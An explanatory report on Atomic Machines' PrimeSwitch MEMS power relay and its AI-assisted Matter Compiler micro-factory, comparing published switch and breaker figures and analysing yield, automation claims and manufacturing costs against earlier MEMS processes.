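Cenfire, a company in Santa Barbara, California, announced on 30 November 2026 that its CF2140 MEMS switch had entered production. The switch's moving part is a silicon membrane instead of the usual metal beam, which can weaken after repeated bending. According to the announcement, reproduced in RF Globalnet's *Cenfire Reinvents The Switch*, the CF2140 completed more than 18 billion cycles in qualification tests without a failure.

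Cenfire doesn't give a voltage, current or power with that result. It lists the switch's lifetime under hot switching as a separate figure, so it probably ran the 18 billion cycles without a load. The number may also be a total for many samples, since one switch operating 1,000 times a second would take almost seven months to reach it.

The test is good evidence that a tiny moving part can bend billions of times without breaking. It has little bearing on a power breaker, which might open once a day at most, or about 7,300 times in 20 years. A breaker's contacts are less likely to fail from bending than from heat and small arcs, which an unloaded test doesn't produce. Cenfire includes AI data centers among its markets, but they also need switches for signals and test equipment, where billions of cycles are useful.

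### Hybrid breakers for higher power

Most other hybrid breakers are for much larger systems than the breaker Atomic Machines proposes. In July 2026, Diversified Technologies launched one for 5,000 to 20,000 volts, about 6 to 25 times the voltage in an 800-volt rack. Switchgear Magazine's *DTI introduces hybrid MVDC breaker* reports a starting price of $10,000 and a life of more than one million cycles, which the company calculated but did not claim to have tested. The company mentions data centers as a use, but at these voltages the breaker would go between the grid and the converters that supply the 800-volt bars.

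The German research project HybSchaDC2 is closer in voltage. ELEKTRONIKPRAXIS reported in September 2026 that the project's researchers are working on hybrid relays for DC networks of up to 1,500 volts. But their target of 3,500 amps is about 23 times the PS-150's rating.

*MVDC Circuit Breaker*, an undated product brochure, describes the nearest large-scale equivalent to Atomic Machines' idea. An electromagnetic actuator opens contacts in a vacuum within a few hundred microseconds, and the current moves to semiconductors and then to voltage limiters. The manufacturer says it tested the breaker at 6,000 volts and 7,000 amps. The contacts open several times more slowly than Atomic Machines claims for PrimeSwitch, but they are part of a complete breaker that has reportedly interrupted a very large current. Georgia Tech is also developing a hybrid breaker, whose mechanical switch it describes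 as ten times faster than existing technology.

The baseline for all of these products is the ordinary contactor, represented in the table below by the Rincon Power model mentioned earlier. Some contactors can switch more current than their continuous rating. Kilovac, for example, lists an overload of 500 amps for its 150-amp vacuum relay, though only at 320 volts.

### The published figures

In this table, a relay's time covers only its contacts, while a breaker's time covers the interruption of a fault. Blank cells mark figures missing from the cited material.

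| Device | Time | Resistance or loss | Voltage | Current | Isolation | Size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeSwitch PS-150 (relay) | Opens in 50 µs | 200 µΩ; 4.5 W at 150 A | 1,500 V when open | 150 A | Metal gap | 9.5 × 3 mm | Company claims; loss calculated |
| Breaker built around PS-150 | Zero current after about 169 µs | | 800 V | 150 A | Needs a second contact | | Calculation with assumed parts |
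| ABB SACE Infinitus (breaker) | Interrupts in under 25 µs | About 3 kW at 2,500 A | 1,000 V | 2,500 A | Built-in mechanical switch | | Certified and in use; speed is ABB's figure |
| Power Integrations and Ideal Power (breaker) | | | 800 V | | | | Working prototype |
| Menlo Micro MM9200 (relay chip) | Switches in 5–10 µs | 6 mΩ typical | At least 300 V | 10 A | Metal gap | 6.5 × 6.0 mm | Preliminary product brief |
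| Menlo Micro Navy module (breaker) | | | 1,000 V | 125 A | | About 1 × 1 inch | Load tests of four modules; reported field trials |
| Cenfire CF2140 (relay chip) | | | | | | | 18 billion cycles; load not stated |
| Diversified Technologies (hybrid breaker) | | | 5,000–20,000 V | | | | Calculated lifetime |
| HybSchaDC2 (hybrid relay) | | | Up to 1,500 V | Up to 3,500 A | | | Research project |
| *MVDC Circuit Breaker* (hybrid breaker) | Breaks in a few hundred µs | | 6,000 V | 7,000 A | | | Manufacturer's test |
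| Rincon Power contactor | Closes in 25 ms | | 1,000 V | 150 A | Metal gap | | Distributor's listing |

### Could another company build it?

No published figures for these products match the PS-150's combination of low resistance, speed, voltage and size. Menlo's chip opens faster but has 30 times the resistance and a fifteenth of the current rating. ABB's breaker handles far more current but needs liquid cooling. If independent tests confirm Atomic Machines' figures, PrimeSwitch will be a new kind of component.

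Atomic Machines makes the stronger claim that no existing factory could have produced PrimeSwitch. Its patents describe a plunger, a permanent magnet, coils and magnetic plates, which must all fit in a package almost a centimeter wide. Watchmakers already assemble metal parts at this scale. The springy fingers and shallow metal pockets in the contact patents are finer, but chipmaking tools can produce similar shapes in some metals. A competitor could perhaps make the contacts in one factory and assemble them with the magnet and coils in another.

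That route might be slow, expensive or too imprecise. Atomic Machines could support its claim by publishing the tolerances PrimeSwitch requires and identifying the ones existing manufacturers can't meet. Until it does, the claim is plausible but unproven. The patents may be a bigger obstacle for competitors, since those granted in the United States could protect the contact designs until the mid-2040s.

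Competitors also don't need to copy the relay. A data center operator would accept any reasonably priced breaker that stops a fault, wastes little power and fits in the available space.

### The case for the alternatives

The case for solid-state breakers is strongest where speed matters most, because they can interrupt current without waiting for contacts to open. Infineon (2026) also promotes them for wear-free switching, remote diagnosis and control of the surge in current when equipment is connected. PrimeSwitch can't limit that surge on its own.

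Their main weakness, heat, is also the easiest to reduce gradually. A manufacturer can add transistors or wait for better ones, and AI racks increasingly have liquid cooling for their chips anyway. A PrimeSwitch breaker also has some semiconductor costs. If the resistance of power transistors keeps falling, PrimeSwitch's advantage will shrink.

Menlo's best argument is the evidence from load tests at 1,000 volts. Its switches also open when control power fails, and Garcia told Winning that making them takes only 15 masking steps and no specialized lithography. Menlo still has to show that its modules can survive a short circuit, but so does Atomic Machines.

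Contactors are enough for jobs that don't need microsecond protection, such as disconnecting a rack before a technician unplugs it. A suitable contactor can break its rated current and isolate the circuit without transistors, a clamp or a second contact. For these jobs, PrimeSwitch would have to save enough space or reduce heat enough to justify its extra parts.

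## What does the Matter Compiler do, and what part does AI play in it?

The Matter Compiler is a factory of robotic stations that shape, join and measure very small parts. It takes in raw materials and a file of instructions and produces finished micro-machines. Atomic Machines says AI's roles are to correct the work, run experiments and design new products. The company gave few details of the machinery at its launch. Its job advertisements, most from before the launch, give more, including details of what was still unfinished.

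### From a file to a finished part

A software compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. For the Matter Compiler, the program is a process graph, a diagram of boxes and connecting lines. Atomic Machines' advertisement for a web programmer, *Frontend Systems Developer*, describes the editor in which people draw these graphs. Some boxes stand for materials, workpieces or tools, and others for manufacturing steps or inspections. The editor checks the graph against the company's catalogs and exports it as JSON, a text format that other programs can read. Engineers keep the files in GitLab, a service for tracking changes to code.

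The "code" that determines the device is therefore something like a recipe. A recipe for a metal spring might be to cut the spring from a sheet of foil with a laser, measure it, smooth its edges in a chemical bath, measure it again and bond it to a base. This example is made up, because the company hasn't published a real recipe. The advertisement lists manufacturing and process engineers as the editor's users, so people were still writing the recipes at that time.

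The company calls its stations Nodes. Each Node automates one class of manufacturing process, and all of them share a hardware and software platform, as Atomic Machines explained when it advertised for an executive to run their development. In Atomic Machines' *Mechanical Engineer*, the company lists the processes it wants engineers to automate:

- physical vapor deposition, which coats a surface by condensing a vapor on it, usually in a vacuum
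- laser micromachining, which cuts and drills
- electrochemical processes, which use a current in a liquid to add or remove metal
- dispensing small amounts of fluid
- bonding and joining
- picking up parts and placing them precisely

None of these processes is new, and chip plants also use vapor deposition and electroplating. The new part would be combining them in one programmable system and using them on materials that chip plants keep out. Traces of the wrong metal can ruin transistors, so a chip plant can't simply add a new material to its line.

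Assembly is another large difference from chipmaking. A chip plant builds its devices in layers on a wafer, while the Matter Compiler's robots can assemble separate parts. In its 2024 job listing *Lead Robotics Mechanical Design Engineer*, Atomic Machines was already looking for someone to design robots that handle microscopic parts, and it wanted the robots' performance tested to below one micron. Parts this small are hard to handle because they stick to things. If a part shrinks tenfold in every direction, its weight falls a thousandfold, but the forces that hold it to a gripper fall much less, so a robot may pick it up easily and then be unable to let go.

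Cameras help guide the robots. According to Atomic Machines' *Head of Robotics Software Engineering*, Python software puts the steps in order and handles errors, while faster C++ code controls the motion. The company also develops its own motor controllers.

Atomic Machines hasn't disclosed which of these processes it uses to make PrimeSwitch, in what order, or how many steps the relay takes. It also hasn't said which materials are in its library, how precise each process is, which instruments do the measuring or how long it takes to build one device. The abstracts of its relay and contact patents are about the parts and don't give these details.

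### How much of it is automatic?

On its launch page, the company calls the Matter Compiler a "self-driving fab" (a fab is a fabrication plant), but two months earlier it was still some way from that. In a job ad posted on 6 August, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer, Manufacturing Systems* (2026), Atomic Machines wrote that its robots were mature enough "to bring the Matter Compiler online" but that the manufacturing software had to catch up. Its engineers hadn't agreed on the software's basic design, such as how much of it to run in the cloud, and the company warned that it might have to throw away some of their current work. The new engineer would design workflows that connect manual and automated steps.

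Other advertisements from before the launch also suggest that people do some of the work. Atomic Machines wanted contract technicians in Emeryville to carry out repetitive, high-precision chemical processes for production and development, on a shift ending at 10:30 p.m. It also wanted assemblers to work with hand tools, although they may have been building the factory's own equipment. The company calls its plant a "Hybrid Fab". These advertisements don't define the term, but it could refer to a mixture of people and robots.

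In the launch release, Atomic Machines wrote that PrimeSwitch "exists because the Matter Compiler exists". That claim is compatible with the advertisements if automated stations made the first relays and people did some of the work between stations. Such a plant could well make evaluation samples, but it would not yet be a system in which, as the company puts it, code alone determines the product.

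### Why measure after every step?

A process with many steps needs each one to be extremely reliable, because the chances of success multiply. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, the share of good parts at the end is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37 percent

| Success rate of each step | Good parts after 20 steps | After 100 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
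| 99% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 97% |

Measuring each part during production saves work, because the factory can scrap a bad part as soon as it fails. Each good part then takes about 173 steps, counting those wasted on bad parts, compared with about 273 if the factory checks only at the end. But measuring and scrapping alone don't raise the yield, which stays at 37 good parts for every 100 started.

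The yield rises if the factory can repair faults as well as find them. Suppose it could repair nine out of ten failed parts, for example by repeating a cut that was too shallow. Each step would then succeed 99.9 percent of the time, and 90 percent of the parts would be good.

Building parts separately also helps. If the 100 steps produce ten components, ten steps each, the factory can test every component and assemble only the good ones. A good device would then take only about 106 steps, ignoring any failures during assembly. A chip plant can't do this within a single chip, because it builds each layer on top of the last and can't replace a bad one.

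Laser cutting is one step that needs checking. *Laser-Assisted Material Phase-Change and Expulsion Micro-Machining Process* (2021), a patent application with no known connection to Atomic Machines, explains that molten metal hardens into burrs along the cut. Burrs tens of microns across can be as large as the part's own features. When the inventors cut two sets of interlocking copper fingers, burrs between them caused short circuits. Scrubbing could have broken the fingers, so the inventors removed the burrs with an electrochemical process, which acts fastest on sharp edges. Inspecting a part before and after this treatment would show whether it was needed and whether it had worked.

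### What "deterministic" process control means

Holden describes the Matter Compiler's approach as "Deterministic process control, not statistical." Statistical process control goes back to Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Labs in the 1920s. A factory measures a sample of its parts at regular intervals and plots the results on a chart. The normal spread of the results sets the limits, typically three standard deviations on either side of the average. If a result falls outside them, someone looks for the cause.

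When a factory makes the same part thousands of times, earlier parts are a good guide to the next. They are a poorer guide when it makes ten copies of one design and then switches to another. Atomic Machines says it measures every part after every operation and lets the part continue only if it is within specification, which is sensible for a factory that is supposed to change products often.

Some other manufacturers also check every part. Electronics factories photograph each circuit board as it moves down the line, and chipmakers test every chip and adjust their tools between batches of wafers. Atomic Machines' approach is more demanding because it requires a check after each operation.

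The word "deterministic" describes the rule for accepting a part. The process and the measurements still vary. Suppose a part must be within 1 micron of its intended width, and the instrument can be wrong by half a micron. To be sure that every accepted part is good, the factory must accept only those that measure within half a micron of the intended width, so it will reject some good parts.

Small inspection errors add up over 100 steps, as do errors in the steps themselves. In the 99 percent example, if the inspections missed one defect in 20, about 5 percent of the finished parts would contain a hidden fault. If the inspections also rejected one good part in 200 at each step, the yield would fall from 37 percent to about 22 percent.

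Some faults don't show up in measurements of a part's shape. A camera can't detect a gap inside a bonded joint. A contact may have exactly the right dimensions and still wear out too soon, and testing its full life would use up the part. The factory therefore has to test a sample and estimate the life of the other parts statistically. If the specification is wrong, every part may pass and the device may still fail. Atomic Machines warned applicants for a job in electrical testing that they would work on devices with "unknown failure modes".

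Atomic Machines still uses statistics in practice. In its job posting *Staff Mechanical Engineer*, the company asks for "statistically significant testing" of the robots that handle the parts.

### AI that corrects the process

In the launch release, which Simplify reproduces, Atomic Machines says the system already measures every operation and corrects it in real time. Holden adds that the AI "adapts to errors". Neither the release nor Holden's thread gives an example or says how much the corrections improve the yield.

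In the simplest case, a laser cuts a slot half a micron too wide, and the system makes the next cut half a micron narrower. Ordinary control software can do this when one setting determines one dimension. Machine learning is more useful when many settings affect one another, or when the system has to recognize a defect in an image. The company doesn't say which of its corrections depend on AI.

The advertisements suggest that some of this was still being built. Atomic Machines advertised for a *Staff Data Engineer (Manufacturing Experience Required)* to build the data systems for training machine-learning models and monitoring processes as they run. The software engineer it sought in August 2026 would record data from the machines in a form that AI could use. Some automatic correction is very likely working today, since precision robots need it, but how much of it comes from AI is unknown.

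### AI that runs experiments

Atomic Machines also says its AI runs experiments on the factory's hardware to test simulation results. Holden calls these "hardware-in-the-loop experiments" and says they continuously produce data for training the AI. Both statements are in the present tense, so the company is claiming this works now.

Such an experiment might look for the best way to cut a new metal. The AI would choose the laser's power, speed and other settings, the machine would make a cut, and the instruments would measure it. The AI would then use the result to choose the next settings. Five settings with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations. At two minutes per cut, trying them all would take about 139 days. If a model could predict which few hundred were worth trying, the search would take a day or less.

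This is a plausible use of AI, and the Matter Compiler should suit it because the machine that makes a part can pass the part directly to an instrument. The same data could help with later products that use the same materials and processes, but a product that needed a new material would require new experiments.

But the company gives no results, and it doesn't say how many experiments the AI has run, whether an engineer has to approve them, or what the AI found that the company's engineers hadn't. People still do a lot of the experimental work. For example, the executive in charge of the Nodes was to lead their development from early prototypes and planned experiments to commercial use.

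### AI that designs the machine

The most ambitious role for AI is to turn a written request into a working device. Atomic Machines calls this "Prompt-to-Product" and describes it as an aim on its Matter Compiler page. Holden is less clear, writing in the present tense that the company's generative AI produces both the device design and the instructions for building it, but adding that prompt-to-product manufacturing will come "at maturity".

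Atomic Machines illustrates the idea with a pump. A user describes what the pump should do, and software produces a design. Before production, the system reports that it has checked the CAD model (the computer drawing), validated the process graph, optimized time and cost, and met the performance targets. The user then approves the design, and the factory builds the pump.

All four checks come before the factory has built anything, so the performance check must rely on simulation, perhaps with data from earlier devices. Simulations predict fairly well how a beam bends or how heat spreads through metal. Friction, wear and the sticking of tiny surfaces are much harder to predict, and they matter in almost any machine with moving parts. The company's phrase "one-shot" implies that the first device would work, but an AI that needed five attempts would still be very useful if each took only a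 few days.

The request may also be incomplete. Someone who asks for a small pump may forget to mention that the liquid is corrosive or that the pump has to run for ten years. A human designer would ask about such requirements, and the AI would have to do the same or make the right assumption.

Before the launch, the company was hiring people to build parts of this system. Its *AI CAD Engineer* advertisement was for someone to develop software that turns specifications into designs its factory can make. A fuller version of the advertisement mentions automatically exploring and combining designs "from a library of components". This is easier than inventing a machine from nothing, and a sensible place to start.

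The clearest evidence about timing is the August 2026 advertisement, in which Atomic Machines said it was building a platform on which process developers, "and eventually in-the-loop physical AI", could safely program the factory. AI may already have been suggesting designs or drafting process graphs by then, but the company still described AI programming the factory directly as a future step.

AI probably didn't design PrimeSwitch. The company says it chose the product in about 2020, and it had built several generations of prototypes by late 2024, according to its Wellfound profile. The company's patents name human inventors, but US law requires this, so they don't rule out help from AI. The company hasn't credited AI with the relay's design.

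The company also gives different figures for how quickly it can turn a design into a device. In its Wellfound profile, it claims to go "from bits to atoms in hours", thanks to "direct-write" tools, which draw a pattern straight from a file without a mask. On its launch page, it promises a working device in hours in one place and cycles of weeks or days in another. The hours may cover only building the device, and the weeks or days the whole cycle of design, building and testing.

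### How is it different from a 3D printer?

Holden says a 3D printer makes a different shape from each file, while the Matter Compiler makes a different machine. A 3D printer can make a part such as a gear, but a motor also needs magnets, wire, insulation and bearings, and someone has to put them together. In its advertisements, the company says that 3D printing makes parts from one material with one process, while its own system uses many materials and processes to make a complete device.

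This is a fair description of most 3D printing, but there are more exceptions than Holden suggests. Some printers use several materials in one job, and hobbyists print hinges and gear trains that move as soon as they come off the machine. Holden also claims that no manufacturing technology so far "produces a different machine from a different digital input". Electronics factories come close. The robots on a circuit-board line can assemble a radio in the morning and a thermostat in the afternoon, and the main changes are a new file and different reels of components. But these factories depend on others to make the components, and they don't build moving mechanisms with features a few microns wide. If the Matter Compiler makes and assembles its own components, it goes considerably further than they do.

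The comparison with a software compiler is also limited because nobody has shown that a fixed set of manufacturing processes can make any machine, whereas programmers can combine a processor's fixed set of instructions to carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. The Matter Compiler can make only what its Nodes and materials allow, so the company's claim in the release that a new device needs no new manufacturing process can be true only of devices that suit the existing Nodes. The company developed those Nodes with its first product in mind. A pump for corrosive liquids, for example, might need a seal or a coating that no current Node can make.

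### Seven domains and two purposes

Atomic Machines uses a grid to show what it hopes to build. The rows are seven domains of physics. The columns are two purposes: a machine can deliver energy or matter, or it can handle information. On its launch page, Atomic Machines fills the 14 cells with what it says exists today:

| Domain | Delivers energy or matter | Handles information |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | PrimeSwitch | The semiconductor industry |
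| Mechanical | Nothing | Motion and pressure sensors, microphones |
| Fluidic | Inkjet droplets | Diagnostic cartridges |
| Thermal | Nothing | Infrared cameras, flow sensors |
| Electromagnetic and optical | Lasers and LEDs | Micromirrors |
| Charged particle | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chemical | Nothing | Nothing |

PrimeSwitch is the company's only product in the grid. By the company's count, industry has mastered one cell, electronics, and six are empty. It suggests filling them with motors and grippers, heat pumps, small X-ray sources, thrusters, fuel cells and smell sensors. Elsewhere it mentions cooling channels inside AI chips and robots that work inside the body. It hasn't announced any of these as a product.

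The grid makes the field look emptier than it is. Menlo Micro already sells tiny metal relays, which belong in the same cell as PrimeSwitch. Other manufacturers sell MEMS gas sensors, which belong in the chemical row, and MEMS loudspeakers for earphones, which deliver mechanical energy. Atomic Machines may consider these products too limited to count, but it doesn't explain how it decided what to include.

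Some cells are also empty for reasons other than manufacturing. A tiny motor has little power, and a robot inside the body needs an energy source, a way to communicate and years of medical trials. A better factory would make such devices easier to try but wouldn't solve those problems.

### Why it is not atom-by-atom assembly

The smallest features made by Atomic Machines' Matter Compiler are thousands of atoms wide, whereas the fictional matter compilers in *The Diamond Age* place individual atoms. A copper cube 5 microns wide is about 20,000 atoms across and contains roughly 10 trillion atoms. A machine that placed a million atoms every second would need about four months to build the cube.

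Vapor deposition adds material as separate atoms, but they land at random. The operator controls the layer's thickness and area, but not the position of each atom. Even a robot that places parts to within a tenth of a micron can be off by the width of about 400 atoms.

Some descriptions of the company repeat this confusion. The investment fund F4 Fund wrote that Atomic Machines was focused on atomically precise manufacturing, which is only the company's distant goal. The newsletter SignalRaise called its work "manufacturing at molecular scale". According to Popa, Holden compares the Matter Compiler to a ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins from genetic instructions. Both make different products from different code, but a ribosome, unlike the Matter Compiler, builds with individual molecules, joining amino acids one at a time.

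Researchers can place individual atoms, but only to build very small structures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing atom-by-atom fabrication for parts of quantum computers, where the exact position of each atom affects how the device behaves. *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (Posch, 2026) describes an effort to build carbon structures mechanically with a scanning tunneling microscope, an instrument whose tip can be as sharp as a single atom.

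## Can one factory make many different micro-machines cheaply?

Atomic Machines' largest claim is about cost. In its launch release, the company says that a lot size of one "carries no engineering charge and no process development", and that the same factory can make any design in high volume. Manufacturers usually have to choose between a machine shop, which makes a single part at a high price, and a dedicated line, which makes millions cheaply once its tooling is paid for. The company says its factory avoids this choice because it needs neither tooling nor a fixed process.

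### From a wafer to a moving part

MEMS manufacturers start with a wafer, a thin disc usually made of silicon and often 150 or 200 millimeters across. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, most of their processes repeatedly deposit a layer of material, pattern it, and remove the areas the design doesn't need. Some layers are temporary supports, which an acid or vapor dissolves at the end so that the beam or membrane above can move. The factory then saws the wafer into chips, and packages and tests each one.

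Each step before the wafer is sawn into chips processes all the chips at once. A 200-millimeter wafer has room for about 7,000 chips of 4 square millimeters, a typical size for a motion sensor. A step that takes an hour per wafer therefore works out to about half a second per chip.

It is hard for one factory to make many different micro-machines because a new device usually needs a new sequence of steps. A designer of ordinary chips rearranges transistors that the foundry (a contract factory) has already measured in detail. In MEMS, the layers are the moving parts, so their thickness and stiffness determine how the device works. Fitzgerald, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *Translational Engineering*, give the example of a membrane, whose stiffness rises with the cube of its thickness. To keep the stiffness within 10 percent of its target, the factory has to keep the thickness within about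 3 percent. A film that suits a pressure sensor may be too stiff for a microphone, and changing its thickness can disrupt later steps.

Atomic Machines describes the industry's problem fairly. Jean-Christophe Eloy, founder of the market research firm Yole Développement, noticed the pattern in 2001 and called it "one product, one process, one package". Most companies still hadn't solved the problem when Eloy spoke at an industry conference in 2010, according to Tech Design Forum's *Overcoming manufacturing challenges in MEMS*. Gomez, who runs the MEMS foundry Rogue Valley Microdevices, wrote in 2025 that with a few exceptions it was still a "single product, single process world". The Heterogeneous Integration Roadmap's *MEMS and Sensor Integration* (2026) adds that shrinking a sensor doesn't always improve it, so MEMS makers can't rely on the steady miniaturization that made chips cheap.

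### What a new device costs to develop

Alissa Fitzgerald and Carolyn White, whose firm sells development services and has worked on more than 400 MEMS projects, estimate in SEMI's *MEMS product development* that a device of medium complexity takes an average of four years and $4 million to reach the point where a foundry can mass-produce it. The $4 million covers only engineering. In 2010, Yole estimated that bringing a product to market also took four years, but cost $45 million. Yole's figure is probably so much higher because a company also has to pay for management, sales and other expenses during those years.

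MEMS designers traditionally spend more than half their effort on the manufacturing process, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *How To Cut The Cost Of MEMS Device Manufacturing*. They also learn slowly, because each attempt requires another run of wafers. According to EEJournal's *Letting Process Drive MEMS Design* (2012), a sensor with a few moving parts can take five years, compared with about 18 months for a chip with billions of transistors.

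Design mistakes are expensive too. In *MEMS Packaging in Product Development*, Fitzgerald (2021) estimates that a chip layout that doesn't fit its package adds $50,000 to $300,000 and two to four months to a project. An actuator that is too weak adds more than $500,000 and at least six months, because the designers have to start again on both the actuator and its process. A factory that could build a corrected actuator in a week would save most of that time, even if each actuator were expensive.

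Small markets are also hard to serve because a MEMS factory costs at least $100 million to build and its owner needs to keep it busy. Large foundries commonly require orders of 5,000 wafers a year, or 35 million chips if each wafer holds 7,000 small ones. Fitzgerald and colleagues put the absolute minimum at 100 of the smaller wafers a year, which would still yield about 400,000 chips of that size. An inventor who needs 5,000 pumps a year for a medical instrument would bring such a foundry little business, and Atomic Machines' offer would be most valuable to this sort of customer.

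### Earlier general-purpose processes

Engineers have tried to avoid "one product, one process" for more than thirty years. Multi-User MEMS Processes (MUMPs), a service that began in North Carolina in the early 1990s, keeps the process fixed and lets customers change only the pattern. The best-known version has three layers of polysilicon (a form of silicon) with a layer of gold on top. The foundry combines many customers' drawings on one set of masks, so each customer pays thousands of dollars for a few chips instead of paying for a whole run. Researchers have used it to make tiny motors, gears and hinged mirrors.

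But the layers are only about 2 microns thick, and customers can't change that. A customer who needs a thicker spring has to go elsewhere and develop a process. A later version, MetalMUMPs, grew out of work on small relays and added a thick layer of nickel. So a shared process for metal switches existed about two decades before PrimeSwitch.

Other foundries tried to reuse parts of a process. Silex, a Swedish foundry, grouped its standard steps into blocks that engineers can rearrange for each new device. The materials still limit the order of the steps. For example, if one material can't survive high temperatures, no hot step can follow it. The same limits apply to the Matter Compiler's recipes. The French research institute CEA-Leti developed a process for many kinds of sensor. EEJournal (2014) reported that the first product design for this process was a 4-square-millimeter chip with three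 accelerometers and three gyroscopes. This showed that one process could make two related devices, but those devices are much more alike than a pump and a relay.

LIGA, a German process whose name stands for lithography, electroplating and molding, can make much taller metal parts. Researchers in Karlsruhe developed it around 1980 to make nozzles for enriching uranium. X-rays from a particle accelerator pass through a mask into a thick layer of plastic. A solvent removes the exposed plastic, and electroplating fills the gaps with metal. The parts can be hundreds of microns tall with details a few microns wide, but their walls go straight up, and someone usually has to assemble them into a mechanism. Few manufacturers had access to suitable X-rays. Swiss watchmakers still use a cheaper version, which relies on ultraviolet light, to make small wheels and levers.

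The closest precedent for the Matter Compiler is EFAB, a process developed at the University of Southern California in the late 1990s and commercialized by Microfabrica. Software slices a computer model into layers. For each layer, the factory electroplates a structural metal and a sacrificial one, usually copper, then grinds the surface flat. After dozens of layers, a chemical dissolves the sacrificial metal and leaves a complete mechanism, such as a gear train already on its axles. The process can build thousands of devices on one wafer.

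EFAB therefore made different metal machines with moving parts from different digital files, without assembly. But each new layer pattern needed its own mask, and the process offered only a few metals, with no permanent magnets or liquids. Microfabrica worked on surgical tools and the fine metal probes used to test computer chips, and its income from EFAB came from a narrow range of products. Technoprobe, an Italian maker of such probes, eventually bought the company.

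Two-photon printing needs no mask. A laser hardens liquid resin only at its focus, where the light is intense enough for molecules to absorb two photons at once. Moving the focus draws a solid object with details well under a micron, including interlocking parts that can move. But the material is nearly always a polymer, and large objects take a long time to draw. The PS-150 package has a volume of about 210 cubic millimeters. A printer that hardened 10 million points a second, each with a volume of 0.02 cubic microns, would need about 12 days to fill it. Printers can use larger points for the interior to save time, but the method still suits tiny lenses and laboratory work better than power equipment.

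Robotic micro-assembly offers the widest choice of materials because the parts can come from different processes. Zyvex, a Texas company that set out in 1997 to build a molecular assembler, spent part of the 2000s on robots that put together MEMS parts. It ended up selling instruments, including manipulators for electron microscopes. In 2015 DARPA, the US defense research agency, chose ten teams for a program to assemble material from atomic to micron scale and from micron to millimeter scale. Ordinary assembly robots became very good at assembling products such as phone cameras, but their grippers and fixtures usually fit only one design.

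| Approach | Materials | Smallest features | Tooling for a new design | Moving parts | Commercial result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUMPs | Polysilicon, gold; nickel in one version | About 2 µm | Shared masks | Yes, in thin layers | Prototypes, teaching |
| LIGA | Electroplated metals, molded plastics | A few µm or less | A mask, sometimes a mold | Usually after assembly | Watch parts, small gears |
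| EFAB | A few metals | About 20 µm | A mask for each different layer | Yes, without assembly | Chip-testing probes, surgical tools |
| Two-photon printing | Mostly polymers | Under 1 µm | None | Yes, within limits | Laboratory printers, tiny lenses |
| Robotic micro-assembly | Almost any | Depends on the parts | Often grippers and fixtures | Yes | Cameras, optical parts |

Atomic Machines calls the Matter Compiler the first in a new class of manufacturing systems. EFAB could already make different machines from different files, within its limits, so the claim is too broad if it refers only to that ability. It is more credible if it refers to combining many materials, micron-sized features, moving parts and assembly in one system without tooling for each design. None of the five approaches does all of this, so if the Matter Compiler does, it is probably the first.

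Others are pursuing the same combination. DARPA (2025) presented a program to print complete microsystems voxel by voxel (a voxel is a three-dimensional pixel) and proposed testing the material during the build. The program aims to reduce the number of manufacturing tools from 1,000 today to 10. These are only goals, but they suggest that Atomic Machines may soon have competitors.

### Where the two kinds of factory break even

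A simple formula gives the cost of one good device:

unit cost = (development + tooling) ÷ number of good units + (machine time + materials) ÷ yield

Each device's share of the fixed cost shrinks as production grows, while the cost of making each additional device stays about the same. Conventional MEMS have a high fixed cost and a low cost per additional device. Atomic Machines says it has nearly eliminated the fixed cost, but it hasn't published the cost of making each additional device.

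In an invented example, a wafer process costs $20 million to develop and then $1 per device. A flexible factory needs no development but spends $20 on each device. Both per-device figures include losses from bad parts.

| Units made | Wafer process, cost per unit | Flexible factory, cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20,001 | $20 |
| 100,000 | $201 | $20 |
| 1,000,000 | $21 | $20 |
| 10,000,000 | $3 | $20 |

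The two cost the same when the development bill equals the extra cost of the flexible devices:

20,000,000 ÷ (20 − 1) ≈ 1.05 million units

The flexible factory is cheaper than the wafer process only below that number. Replacing the $20 million with Fitzgerald and White's $4 million lowers the break-even point to about 210,000 units, while using Yole's $45 million raises it to 2.4 million. The flexible factory's cost per device matters just as much. At $5 each, it would be cheaper up to about 5 million units, but at $100 each, only up to about 200,000.

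PrimeSwitch could sell in large numbers and still stay below a million relays. With one relay on each 100-kilowatt branch, a 1-gigawatt data center needs about 10,000, so reaching 1.05 million would take 105 gigawatts of such data centers. If every 20-kilowatt computer tray also had a relay, each gigawatt would need another 50,000, so about 18 gigawatts would be enough. A flexible factory could make sense at these volumes even at $20 or more per relay, particularly if the alternative is a breaker with many transistors and cooling equipment.

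The example favors Atomic Machines in one respect, because someone always has to design a new device, find out how it fails and prove to customers that it lasts. If designers spend a little over half their effort on the manufacturing process, eliminating that work still leaves almost half. "No engineering charge" can at most mean that the factory doesn't bill for adapting itself to the design.

### How long does each device occupy a machine?

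A wafer process spreads the cost of each step over thousands of devices. The Matter Compiler measures every part after every operation, and if it also builds parts one at a time, the cost of each device includes all the machine time used to make it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a device needs 100 operations of one minute each, including measurement and handling. A station that costs $500,000, lasts five years and runs 80 percent of the time costs about $14 an hour. Each device needs 100 minutes of station time, so the equipment alone costs about $24 per device. Making a million devices a year would take roughly 240 stations, at a cost of $120 million, even if no part failed. If each operation succeeded only 99 percent of the time, a good device would take about 173 operations, as calculated earlier, and its equipment cost would rise to $41.

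Cutting each operation to 10 seconds would reduce the $24 to $4 and the 240 stations to 40. The factory could also process parts in groups. A vacuum chamber or plating bath can coat hundreds at once. Laser cutting, assembly and precise measurement are harder to do in groups, though several tools can work side by side.

The gap between the two methods is smaller for a device as large as the PS-150. Only about 300 devices with its footprint would fit on a 200-millimeter wafer, so a one-hour step would take 12 seconds per device instead of half a second. The relay is also about four times as thick as the wafer, so making it from wafers would still require stacking them or assembling separate parts.

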